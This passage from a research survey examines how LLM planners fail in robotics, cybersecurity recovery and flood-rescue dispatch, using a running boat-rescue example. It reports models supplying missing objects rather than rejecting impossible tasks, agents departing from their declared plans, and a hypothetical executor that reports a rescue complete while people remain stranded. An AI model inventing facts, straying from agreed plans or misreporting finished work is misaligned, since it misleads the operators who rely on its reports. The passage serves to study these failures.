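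Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, measured hallucination in the narrow sense, using household robots simulated in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The LLM receives a task in words and a list of the objects in the scene with their possible states, then writes the goals in temporal logic, which other software uses to make a plan. An output is hallucinated if it mentions an object that is not in the scene or a state that is not allowed. One model gave a chair the state "ARRANGED", but the simulator only allows a chair to be clean, free, grabbed or occupied.

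The researchers made the scene and the task disagree in four ways:

- They added a distractor to the task, such as a warning not to bump into the printer when there was no printer.
- They removed an object that the task needed, such as the books in a task about packing books.
- They renamed objects in the scene, so that a bucket became a pail, and counted it as a hallucination if the model went back to the old name.
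- They replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so that nothing the task needed was there. They call this a scene-task contradiction.

The resulting 2,574 prompts were used to test 12 models, all since superseded. The table gives VirtualHome results for six of the configurations. Each figure is the percentage of objects the model mentioned that were not in the scene.

| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Object removed | Objects renamed | Contradiction |
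|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |

Contradictions produced the most hallucination in nearly every model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an exception. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to reject impossible tasks. The right response to a contradiction is to write no goals, but the models generated goals anyway and supplied whatever was missing. For example, one small model's reasoning text stated that the list contained no washing machine, then continued that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

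Part of the difference probably comes from how the first measure is calculated. If the researchers remove one of four objects that a task needs, a quarter of the objects mentioned by a model that ignores the change will be missing. After a contradiction, every object it mentions for the original task is missing. But a second measure, the share of the known missing objects that appear in the output, is also higher under contradiction for most models. For GPT-4o, it was 31.1% when needed objects were removed and 60.9% under contradiction.

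Renaming is a milder problem. A model that writes "bucket" for "pail" is referring to an object that is in the room, but by a name that the software can't find. A dispatch system could handle much of this with a table of alternative names, as long as no name in it could refer to two real places.

Even an output with no invented objects could be wrong. Among the outputs without a hallucination under contradiction, 73.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were refusals or empty plans, compared with only 19.0% of Llama 3.3 70B's. In many of the others, the model substituted something that was present. For example, one model turned on the shower when asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none. In the flood, a planner that can't find the Hill Street shelter on its list might take everyone back to the dock. That plan would pass a lookup even though it is drift.

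Correcting the models afterwards helped only in part. When Chakraborty and colleagues told the models which objects did not exist and asked for a revision, Llama 3 8B's hallucination rate with distractors fell from 25.6% to 2.3%, but Gemma 2 9B's rate under contradiction fell only from 52.6% to 38.2%.

These prompts were designed to cause errors, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary use. The original prompts are closer to ordinary use, and most models did well on them. But disasters often create the same sort of conflict, for example when a shelter closes or a boat breaks down after the dispatcher has planned around it. The rate for emergency work could be anywhere between the rates for the two sets of prompts, and we can't tell where from tests on household tasks.

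### Looking ahead before choosing a step

A list of names is little help when the actions are free text, so both security planners have the LLM write several candidate actions and estimate what each would achieve.

The NDSS planner uses DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on 68,000 incidents, most of them synthetic. It also retrieves current information about the threats that appear in the logs. It then plans in a loop:

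1. The LLM estimates how far the recovery has come, as six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each condition.
2. It writes three candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the recovery three times, predicting the state after each action and writing the next action until all six numbers reach 1.
4. The planner averages the recovery times for each candidate and picks the one with the shortest average.

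In the flood, this would remove the unnecessary trip to the dock, since sending boat 1 straight to the school finishes the job in four steps instead of five. But the LLM that has to predict these step counts correctly is the same one that wrote the bad candidate.

Hammar and colleagues prove a condition under which the comparison works. Let δ be the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that a sound action achieves. Let η be the model's largest error in predicting the result of an action, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. If at least one candidate is sound and the planner runs enough simulations, it will pick a sound one whenever

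δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1).

This condition is very demanding. If the actual and predicted recoveries both take at most ten steps, and every action that isn't hallucinated saves one step, the condition becomes 1 > 220η, so η must be below about 0.0045. A model that gives a 99% probability to an outcome that is certain to happen has an error of 0.02, more than four times that limit. The planner can still work well without meeting the condition, but the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that every action that isn't hallucinated shortens the recovery, which doesn't follow from the paper's definition.

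Looking ahead can't help if all the candidate actions are hallucinated. To estimate that risk, people check L sample actions and record the share h̄ that are hallucinated. The probability that the true rate h exceeds h̄ by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²L). If 25 of 100 samples are hallucinated, setting ε = 0.15 gives about 99% confidence that the true rate is below 40%. The paper multiplies this 40% limit by itself once for each additional candidate, so the chance that three candidates are all hallucinated is at most 0.4³, or 6.4%. With five candidates, the limit is about 1%. More candidates take longer to evaluate, unless several processors share the work.

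The multiplication treats the candidates as independent, but they come from the same model and prompt. If a model always failed on 40% of incidents and never on the others, the chance that all three candidates fail would be 40%, the same as for a single candidate, and adding more candidates would not lower it. Real models are presumably somewhere between this case and full independence. In the experiments, the measured rate stayed below the bound for every number of candidates tested, but this check used only 30 sampled actions.

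The main experiment covered 25 incidents from four public datasets, including ransomware and denial-of-service attacks. Recovery time was measured as the number of actions, with an action counted twice if it included superfluous steps, so the results don't show how many minutes a security team would save. The NDSS planner averaged 13.46, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17.09 for the full DeepSeek-R1 and 17.28 for OpenAI's o3. The paper's claim of recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of frontier models is based on the comparison with o3, and the gain over Gemini is 17%. The share of failed recoveries hardly differed, at 3.0% for the planner and 3.3% for Gemini.

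The average rose to 20.87 when the planner did not look ahead, to 25.68 without the extra training, which was worse than any of the frontier models, and only to 14.68 without the retrieval step. The researchers found that the training mainly taught the model the style of the expected answers, because the untrained model already identified the right type of action almost as well. Some of the lead over the frontier models may therefore reflect familiarity with the reference plans. All the models in the comparison are now old, and no security operator used the planner in the tests. The researchers consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions.

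### Abstaining when the predictions disagree

In the later planner, Hammar and colleagues added the option of not acting. The LLM again writes N candidates and predicts the time left after each one, Tⁱ, with an average of T̄. The planner then computes a consistency score:

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(Tⁱ − T̄)²).

The score λ is 1 if all the predictions are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the constant β. If λ is above a threshold γ, the planner picks the candidate with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it abstains and gets feedback from an expert or a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network) on the action it would have chosen. It adds the feedback to the prompt and has the LLM write new candidates.

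With the settings in the experiments (N = 3, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9), the planner is very cautious. The researchers give the predictions 10, 12 and 11 as an example of similar estimates. Their squared differences from the average add up to 2, so λ = exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, and the planner would abstain. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11 would give a λ of about 0.82, which is still too low for the planner to act. If the model predicts whole numbers of steps, the planner acts only when all three predictions are identical.

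The score, though, measures whether the candidates agree on how many steps remain, not on what to do. If one candidate sends boat 2 to the school, another sends it to Mill Lane and the third sends it back to the dock, and the LLM predicts eight more steps for each, the score is a perfect 1 even though the candidates conflict. The score would be low if one candidate were excellent and the other two poor, even though the planner would have picked the excellent one.

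To set the threshold, the researchers collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner's choice was hallucinated, checking each by hand. They wanted at most 5% of such cases to get through, so they sorted the 100 scores from lowest to highest and used the score at position ⌈101 × 0.95⌉ = 96 as the threshold. If a new hallucinated case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions relative to the 100 scores. Only five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of getting through is 5/101, just under 5%.

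The 5% bound, which the paper calls an upper bound on the hallucination probability, limits the share of hallucinated choices that get through, not the share of actions carried out that are hallucinated. Suppose half of all sound choices get through. If 200 of 1,000 choices are hallucinated, at most about 10 of those get through along with 400 sound ones, so at most about 2% of the actions carried out are hallucinated. If the incident is so unfamiliar that 900 of the choices are hallucinated, the same 5% bound allows about 45 of them through along with 50 sound ones, so nearly half of the actions carried out could be hallucinated.

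The bound also applies to only one set of candidates, but the planner keeps trying until a set passes. If the model learned nothing from the feedback and each attempt had an independent 5% chance of letting a hallucinated action through, the chance over five attempts would be about 23%. Good feedback should make this chance much lower, and the researchers prove that the process eventually settles on the best action. The proof assumes that the model updates its choices as an ideal statistical learner would and that the feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of progress, but the feedback in the experiments was a written explanation of why the action would or would not work.

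On the same four datasets, the planner took an average of 12.02 actions per recovery, against 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without abstention, its hallucination rate rose from 2% to 6%. It asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. The comparison with the frontier models is somewhat uneven, because the planner receives explanations of what works, which are a large advantage. A flood dispatcher might also find it hard to provide such explanations. Few towns have a virtual copy of their flooded streets, and an expert with time to assess each step could probably also choose it.

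### Conformal prediction in robot planners

The threshold calculation comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing a right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applied it to robots that take instructions in words. The LLM proposes several possible actions, and conformal prediction keeps some of them. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person for help.

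In the boat example, suppose people have marked the right action for 99 past orders, and the system has recorded the LLM's confidence in that action each time (the numbers here are invented). To include the right action 90% of the time, the system sorts these confidence values and uses the tenth lowest, say 0.20, as the cut-off. For a new order, it keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.20. The confidence in the new order's right action is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 values, so it falls below the cut-off in at most one case in ten.

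Suppose the dispatcher types "send the boat to the school". The LLM gives 0.48 to go(boat 1, school), 0.41 to go(boat 2, school) and 0.08 to go(boat 2, Mill Lane). Two actions stay in the set, so the system prompts the dispatcher to choose a boat. If the LLM had given 0.85 to boat 1 and 0.10 to boat 2, only one action would remain and the system would send boat 1. This method handles an ambiguous order better than a consistency score based on time, because both boats might take equally long.

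The guarantee holds on average over many orders, not for each individual order. It also gets weaker over a long plan if the system calibrates each step separately. With a 95% guarantee per step, the twelve-step flood plan has an overall guarantee of 40%, because the twelve 5% risks can add up to 60%. An overall guarantee of 95% would require about 99.6% per step, which means larger sets and more questions.

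Too many questions would make such a system useless in an emergency, so researchers have tried to reduce them. *CoFineLLM* (2025) accounts for conformal prediction while training the LLM, so that fewer wrong actions stay in the set. In its experiments, this produced smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *ENCP* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to robots that navigate by following natural-language instructions.

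The main assumption is still that new orders resemble the calibration data, and a disaster can easily break it. Suppose the 99 past orders came from ordinary days, and then a flood closes half the streets and dispatchers start using names for temporary landing places. The LLM may now give the right action less than 0.20 in three cases out of ten. The sets would contain the right action only 70% of the time, but the system would still report 90%. If the model is overconfident about a wrong action, that action may be the only one in the set, and the system will act without asking anyone.

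Data from earlier floods help, but probably less than you would expect from the number of orders. If one closed bridge affects 80 orders on the same night, those orders are not independent examples. Three hundred orders from three floods may represent the next flood only about as well as three examples would. Some versions of conformal prediction are designed for changing conditions, but they generally need an estimate of how the new data differ from the old, which is hard to get in the first hour of a disaster.

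### When the model is consistently wrong

Consistency scores, like comparisons of several translations of a request, can miss an error that the model repeats. If the model wrongly treats River Road as the only way to the school, all its candidates will use River Road and its predictions will agree.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer to a question. They asked each question 16 times and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Using a larger model may therefore not reduce the errors that consistency checks can't detect.

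The checks did fail on self-consistent errors. One method compares the meaning of repeated answers. The researchers scored it on how reliably it ranked wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) also conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness". They found that retrieving documents helps but can introduce new inconsistencies. With retrieval, a planner that abstains when its predictions disagree might therefore ask more questions about sound plans.

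The objection is serious, but it doesn't completely defeat the abstaining planner, because the planner's threshold comes from real hallucinated cases. If five or more of the 100 calibration cases had scored a perfect 1, the threshold would have been 1 and the planner would never have acted, making it useless but not unsafe. In fact, a threshold of 0.9 was enough, so consistent errors must have been rare in the calibration data. They may be more common elsewhere, since the questions in Tan and colleagues' tests differ from security incidents. The danger is a consistent error missing from the calibration data, such as a false belief about a road that flooded this morning.

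The NDSS planner has less protection because its bound relies on multiplying the risks of separate candidates, and that multiplication fails when errors are consistent.

Asking a different model the same question is a promising way to catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen 2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues also built a detector that uses the activations of a second model as well as those of the first. On self-consistent errors by Llama 3.1 8B in the science questions, it raised the score from 0.79 to 0.87. A dispatch service that buys access to a commercial model usually can't read its activations, but it could still compare the answers of two models.

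That would help most with errors that come from a model's training, because those errors differ from one model to another. It would help much less if both models received the same outdated information, such as a map that doesn't show the fallen tree.

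## Execution mismatch: when the controller cannot or does not carry out the plan

Execution mismatch occurs when the controller cannot or does not carry out a plan, even though the plan matches what the dispatcher asked for and names only boats and places that exist.

A planner predicts the state after each step from its own record of the situation and its own description of what each action does. Let ŝ₀, ŝ₁, ŝ₂ and so on be the predicted states, and s₀, s₁, s₂ the real ones. An execution mismatch occurs at step i if the action aᵢ can't run in the real state sᵢ, if the controller does something other than aᵢ, or if aᵢ runs but the real result differs from ŝᵢ₊₁ in a way that matters to the goal. An action that can't run usually produces an error message, but one that runs and has the wrong effect may not.

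### Six forms of mismatch

The examples below use the flood plan, with one change: the action go now also takes a speed.

| Form | Flood example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data type or unit | The planner writes a speed of 10 and means km/h, but the controller reads metres per second | The boat tries to do 36 km/h in a flooded street |
| State changed after planning | load(boat 2, 3), but one of the three has already waded out of the school | The controller rejects the step, because only two people are waiting |
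| Two steps need the same boat | go(boat 2, school) and go(boat 2, Mill Lane) both start at 14:00 | The controller rejects one of them, because boat 2 is already under way |
| Plan arrives too late | The school can be reached until 14:20 and the trip takes 15 minutes, but the planner finishes at 14:08 | The boat would arrive at 14:23 |
| Beyond physical limits | go(boat 1, Mill Lane) against a current of 3 metres per second, with a top speed of 2.5 | The boat drifts backwards at full power |
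| Executor departs from the plan | After the first run to the school, the executor reports that the job is done | Three people are still at the school |

A planner could find some of these errors by reading the plan, such as the two trips for boat 2 at 14:00 and the word "six" where the controller needs a number. The speed of 10 is harder to catch because it is a valid number in either unit, and the planner would have to check the controller's documentation to know which one applies.

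The other forms of mismatch cannot be detected from the plan's text alone. The step go(boat 2, school) is the same before and after a tree falls across the route. An LLM can account for the current only if the prompt includes the speeds of the water and the boat, and it must then compare them. Lateness depends on how long the planner takes, so a model that reasons for longer might write a better plan but deliver it too late to be useful. An executor departs from a plan only after the planner has finished writing it.

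Putting the relevant fact into the prompt doesn't always help either. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to plan for a one-armed robot. They asked it to pick any tool for driving screws. Their prompt included a warning that the screwdriver was small and hard to grasp, but the model chose it over the power drill because it was lighter. The resulting arm movement would have hit the table, and a person pressed the emergency stop. Checking that the chosen tool existed and suited the request would not have caught the error, because both tools passed those tests.

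### When the executor departs from the plan

Many systems use an LLM both to write the plan and to carry it out. The model gets the plan in its prompt and chooses each action as it goes, so nothing forces it to follow the plan.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models keep to their own plans. It tested three models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the model types commands to do chores in a simulated home, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In SWE-bench Verified, it has to fix reported problems in real software. Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites.

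Each model first declared one of four kinds of plan:

- A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps.
- A sequential plan can change after each step.
- A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, which separate workers complete.
- A search plan consists of several competing plans. The system tries each of them, and an LLM judge picks the best result.

In one condition, the model wrote its plan and a generic executor received it as text. The executor was a ReAct loop, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and then chooses the next. In another condition, ordinary software passed the task to an executor built for the declared kind of plan, so the plan's structure determined what ran next.

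A program scored the generic executor by matching the declared steps to the recorded actions. It counted a run as keeping the plan's structure only if every step it could score appeared in the declared order, though extra actions in between were allowed. Oota and colleagues report that about 22–45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench kept the structure, except for Gemma's runs on the software tasks, where 12.1% did. On WebArena, 42–68% of runs kept it.

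Longer plans fared much worse. On ALFWorld, Qwen kept the structure of 36.5% of plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten. This is partly because of the scoring, since one missed step fails the whole plan. If a model had an 85% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, it would keep 44% of five-step plans but only 14% of twelve-step plans like the flood plan.

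The exact percentages are rather uncertain, because it is apparently hard even for people to decide whether a run followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71% of them, a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34).

Departing from a plan can also be sensible, for example if the mug isn't on the counter where the plan expected it. The success rates show how much strict obedience is worth. These are the figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as a share of all tasks:

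| How the model worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Generic executor, no plan | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Generic executor, plan in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Predefined executor | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Sequential executor | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Hierarchical executor | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Search executor | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Executor the model chose for each task | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, compare the generic executor with the best special one on each benchmark. The predefined executor, which follows a fixed plan exactly, gained far less. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how the special executors divide, revise or retry the work rather than from following the plan exactly.

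The 0.92 is also a poor guide to emergencies. The search executor tried about three plans per task, each in a freshly reset home, but a dispatcher can't restart a flood and send the boat another way. Repetition doesn't explain the whole gain, since the generic executor reached only 0.53 with three attempts, no plan and the same judge choosing among them. The hierarchical executor's 0.84 is more relevant because it doesn't depend on restarting the task. On the software tasks, the generic executor did slightly better without a plan, so the gain over having no plan was about six points.

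The models also could not tell which executor a task needed. Their choices did no better than the same mix of choices assigned to tasks at random. On ALFWorld, an LLM judge's scores for plan quality had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18).

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four LLMs and eight variations of the plan. Reminding the agent of the plan at intervals reduced violations and made it succeed more often, but the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. A system that dispatches boats could go further and have a deterministic program send the steps in order. That would prevent departures from the plan, but the boats would also follow a bad plan exactly.

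None of these tasks involves a vehicle, a deadline or a person in danger. The studies show that a model can depart from a plan in its prompt, and a dispatch agent built this way probably could too. We can't tell from these studies how often it would do so, or how often that would hurt anyone.

### Latent failures: every step succeeds and the goal is lost

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for latent failures in kitchen plans, uses the standard example of a robot that slices raw chicken, cooks it, then slices salad on the same unwashed board. Every action works, but the salad is unsafe. An immediate failure breaks a precondition and blocks the step, such as trying to chop without first picking up a knife. A latent failure breaks no precondition, and it is irreversible if no later action can fix it. Salt missing from a soup can be added later, but washing the board doesn't make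 the salad safe.

The benchmark contains 77 actions and 262 objects from online recipes, which together allow about 46,800 plausible combinations. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in PDDL. A program runs the plan line by line, checks the preconditions and updates the state. It also tracks facts that aren't part of any precondition. If raw meat touches a board, the program marks the board as contaminated, then does the same to whatever touches the board next. After the last step, it searches the final state for contaminated food, ingredients that are still raw and appliances that are still on.

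Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026 on 100 recipes. Each model received the objects, the actions and the rules, and wrote a complete plan without feedback. The table gives the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
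| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |

So at best, 17% of plans were free of errors. The most common immediate failures came from ignoring the robot's physical limits. The prompt stated that the robot could hold only one object at a time, but the models still had it pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. Sending boat 2 to two places at once is a similar error. Invented objects and actions caused only a small share of the failures, so a name lookup would have caught few of them.

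These rates probably overstate the danger in practice. GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting, and the basic prompt did not mention food safety. The program also records a blocked step and continues, so it counts latent failures in plans that a real robot would not have finished.

The same thing can happen in the flood. Suppose a closed canal gate lies between the dock and the school, and the controller has two more actions, open(gate) and close(gate). The planner opens the gate to give boat 2 a short cut on its first trip. The later trips, between the school and Hill Street, don't pass the gate. While the gate is open, water flows towards Hill Street and rises there by one centimetre a minute.

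| Time | What happens | Controller's report | Water level at Hill Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | open(gate) | Done | 30 cm below the shelter floor |
| 14:10 | Boat 2 reaches the school | Done | 25 cm below |
| 14:20 | The first six people go ashore | Done | 15 cm below |
| 14:33 | The last three people go ashore | Done, plan complete | 2 cm below |
| 14:35 | No steps are left | None | Level with the floor |

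Every step succeeds. At 14:33, all thirteen people are at Hill Street, and Mill Lane and the school are empty, so the final state meets the formal goal. Two minutes later, water starts entering the shelter. The only listed effect of open(gate) is that the gate is open, so the predicted state leaves out the rising water, and no precondition tests for it.

If the plan had included closing the gate at 14:10, the water would have stopped 25 cm below the floor. Closing it at 14:45 would stop the rise but leave 10 cm of water in the shelter. The missing step resembles what Lu and colleagues call post-goal neglect, as when a model serves the dish but leaves the stove on.

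Lu and colleagues reduced latent failures by prompting models to predict the effects of each step and check them for hazards before writing the step down. GPT-5.4's latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan and Claude Opus 4.6's from 1.06 to 0.30. But these runs also used a higher reasoning setting for GPT-5.4 and extended thinking for Claude, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, whose settings stayed the same, improved only from 0.50 to 0.37.

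The new prompt also named hazards that the benchmark looks for, such as shared cutting boards and unwashed hands. In a separate test on GPT-5.4, asking the model only to keep track of the state left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, while asking only for the safety checks cut them to 0.55. This suggests much of the benefit depends on someone knowing the hazards in advance. Kitchen hazards are well known, but the people who set up a dispatch system may never have thought about how an open canal gate affects a shelter across town.

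### Repairing a plan from what happened

When a step goes wrong, a system can write a new plan or repair the old one. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-stage repair method. The model first writes an explicit plan. As it works, it compares the results with the plan and looks for the earliest step that the results contradict. It then keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. Before answering, it checks the whole result against every condition of the request.

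Suppose boat 1 has picked up four people at Mill Lane when a fallen tree blocks the way to Hill Street. A repair of this kind would keep the steps go(boat 1, Mill Lane) and load(boat 1, 4), rewrite boat 1's remaining steps, and leave boat 2's trips unchanged. The final check would compare the new plan with the dispatcher's order, so it could also detect whether the new route used River Road.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on planning trips, choosing purchases and answering questions that require web searches. Their headline result, a relative improvement of up to about 94%, comes from the shopping tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 solved 50.8% without the method and 98.3% with it. The 98.3% figure relied on the benchmark's own checking program to identify which conditions the model had not met. When the model had to judge this for itself, it solved 55.8%. On the travel tasks, its score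 rose from 86.0 to 89.3 with its own judgement and to 96.2 with the checker. The researchers describe the results with the checker as an upper bound, not something a user could deploy.

The large gap on the shopping tasks suggests that fixing an error is fairly easy once the model knows which condition it broke. In the flood, a message such as "three people are still at the school" would provide that information, but someone would first have to count the people there. The final check was the most valuable stage. Removing it lowered travel scores by an average of 13.3 points across five models, compared with 4.2 points for removing the stage that looks for the earliest error.

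Errors often became unavoidable well before they were visible. To find the point of no return, the researchers kept the first k steps of a failed travel run, let a model continue and checked whether it could still meet the condition the original run had violated. They could locate this point in 20 runs, and it fell at the first step in four, at the last step in two and in between in the other 14. The method is imprecise, since a single attempt came within one step of the majority result only 63% of the time, but the pattern is plausible. If a planner sends both boats north at 14:00, it may already be too late to reach the school in time by 14:05, though nobody finds out until 14:20.

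A travel itinerary is also much easier to rewrite than a rescue plan already under way. The steps in the travel tasks are searches, so the model can discard half the itinerary without losing anything. Boat 1's trip to Mill Lane can't be undone, so any new plan has to start from where the boats are, with the people and fuel they have left.

### Why replanning does not make mismatch harmless

Many robot systems run in a closed loop, in which the planner chooses a step, reads the result and adjusts the rest of the plan. If that works, mismatches between the original plan and actual conditions may not matter much, because the loop will correct them.

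For many errors this is right. If the planner writes load(boat 2, 9), the controller rejects the step, and the planner can load six and add a second trip. The mistake delays the plan by a few seconds. Lima and colleagues' robots also show how flexible a loop can be. After the emergency stop, the planner waited until the person released it, then switched to the power drill when the user expressed a preference for it. In another test, the robot had to move a full box to a table that it couldn't inspect while carrying the box, so it inspected the table first. The team adapted the system to a farm robot in about a day, though they tested that version only in simulation.

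A feedback loop can correct only the errors that its feedback reveals. Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a ReAct loop, with an update from the kitchen simulator after every step. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The updates reported blocked steps but not hazards, and the researchers attribute the rise to the extra actions that replanning adds, each of which can cause new problems. More than half of the latent failures in the loop were reversible, such as an oven left on, and a check at the end could have fixed them. Irreversible failures also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 per plan.

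The planner may also fail to retrieve the feedback. In the study by Lima and colleagues, the model had to call a tool to find out whether anything had happened. It did so irregularly, sometimes several times in a row, and changes to the prompt did not fix this. In a long task with many objects, it put a box on a table without checking again what was already there. The box fitted only because there was still plenty of room. The study describes these faults but gives no success rates or timings, so it does not show how often they occur.

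Even a planner that checks regularly may receive reports late if the system can check for events only between actions. The farm robot had this limit, so if its battery ran low just after it set off, it kept driving away from its charger until it reached its destination. Suppose boat 2 leaves on a 12-minute trip to the school, and a report comes in after two minutes that the last stretch is blocked. If the boat turned round at once, it would be back four minutes after leaving. If the planner processes the report only when the boat stops at the blockage, say after 11 minutes, the boat gets back 22 minutes after leaving. The 18-minute delay may use up all the time that the people at Mill Lane had.

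Lima and colleagues suggest making actions cancellable and watching for events while they run, or dividing long actions into shorter ones with a check after each. Either change would help boat 2 but would make the software more complicated. Neither would save the shelter at Hill Street if the first sign of trouble is water on the floor. By then, the planner can close the gate and call the boats back, but it can't undo the flooding, so open(gate) should be checked before the controller runs it.

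## Where disaster-response workflows first go wrong

A disaster-response workflow is a plan whose steps are software tools that pass data to one another. To tell dispatchers which streets will be passable tonight, for example, one tool might forecast the rain and another might use that forecast to estimate how deep the water will be. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LLMs write these workflows and located the first error in every faulty one.

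### Tools that sound alike

The benchmark covers 26 published tools. Some find landslides, damaged buildings or objects in fog, while others count crowds, forecast rain or predict how traffic will recover. Several have similar descriptions but different uses, such as one that detects anomalies in forests and another that detects them in cities. Experts defined 81 permitted connections between the tools and the data they produce or accept. The models had to infer what fits together from only a description of each tool with its inputs and outputs, without access to the experts' list.

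Chen and colleagues warn that several flood-analysis tools can look equally relevant to a task but need different inputs. In an invented example, one tool produces a rainfall forecast as JSON, a structured text format, and the next needs an image to detect changes on the ground. The second tool can't read the first tool's output, even though the plan "Forecast the rain, then map the changes" sounds reasonable.

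Of the 233 tasks, 35 need a single tool, 166 need a chain of tools, and 32 branch, so that one output feeds several tools. The reference workflows range from one to nine steps and average 2.5, with only three tasks needing more than four. GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions from finished workflows, without naming the tools or revealing the number of steps, and experts reviewed them twice.

Chen and colleagues queried 14 models in March and April 2026, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 down to the small Ministral-3B. Each model used five planning methods:

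- In direct prompting, it writes the plan at once.
- In chain of thought, it reasons in words first.
- In tree of thoughts, it writes several candidate plans and then votes on which to continue.
- In reasoning via planning, a Monte Carlo search extends partial plans that the model itself has scored as promising.
- In ReAct, it chooses one tool at a time, but no tools ran in this test, so the model made up the results it was reacting to.

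A plan counted as correct only if it had the same number of steps as the reference plan and each step had the same tool, inputs, outputs and links to earlier steps.

### One faulty workflow, step by step

The first point of failure is the earliest step at which a plan differs from the reference. Suppose the flood dispatcher wants to know how fast vehicles can drive through the town this evening. The benchmark has a chain of four tools for this, including a converter that puts the rainfall forecast into the form the flood model accepts. Here is the reference beside a plan that omits the converter.

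| Step | Reference | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forecast the rain | Forecast the rain |
| 1 | Convert the forecast | Predict flood depth from the forecast |
| 2 | Predict flood depth from the converted forecast | Estimate traffic speed from flood depth |
| 3 | Estimate traffic speed from flood depth | No step |

The planner left out the converter, and this one mistake makes the two plans differ in three rows. The scoring program reports only the first difference, a tool mismatch at step 1. The other two follow from it, because the remaining tools are correct but come one step too early. Inserting the converter and renumbering the steps would correct the plan. If the faulty plan ran, the flood model would reject or misread the forecast, leaving the speed model without reliable input.

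At each step, the program checks the step number first, then the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the links to earlier steps. It compares the lengths of the two plans only if every step matches up to the end of the shorter plan. This order affects what the error categories mean. "Tool mismatch" includes tools that the planner skipped or inserted in the middle, as well as tools it confused with similar ones. A surplus step gets its own category only at the end of an otherwise correct plan, so the published share of surplus steps is probably too low. A wrong step number counts as a parameter error, even if the tool and its inputs are right.

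If the planner had included the converter but connected the flood model to the raw forecast, the program would also have classified that as a parameter error, because it compares inputs before links. This may be why errors in the links alone make up less than 2% of first failures under every method.

### Which errors come first

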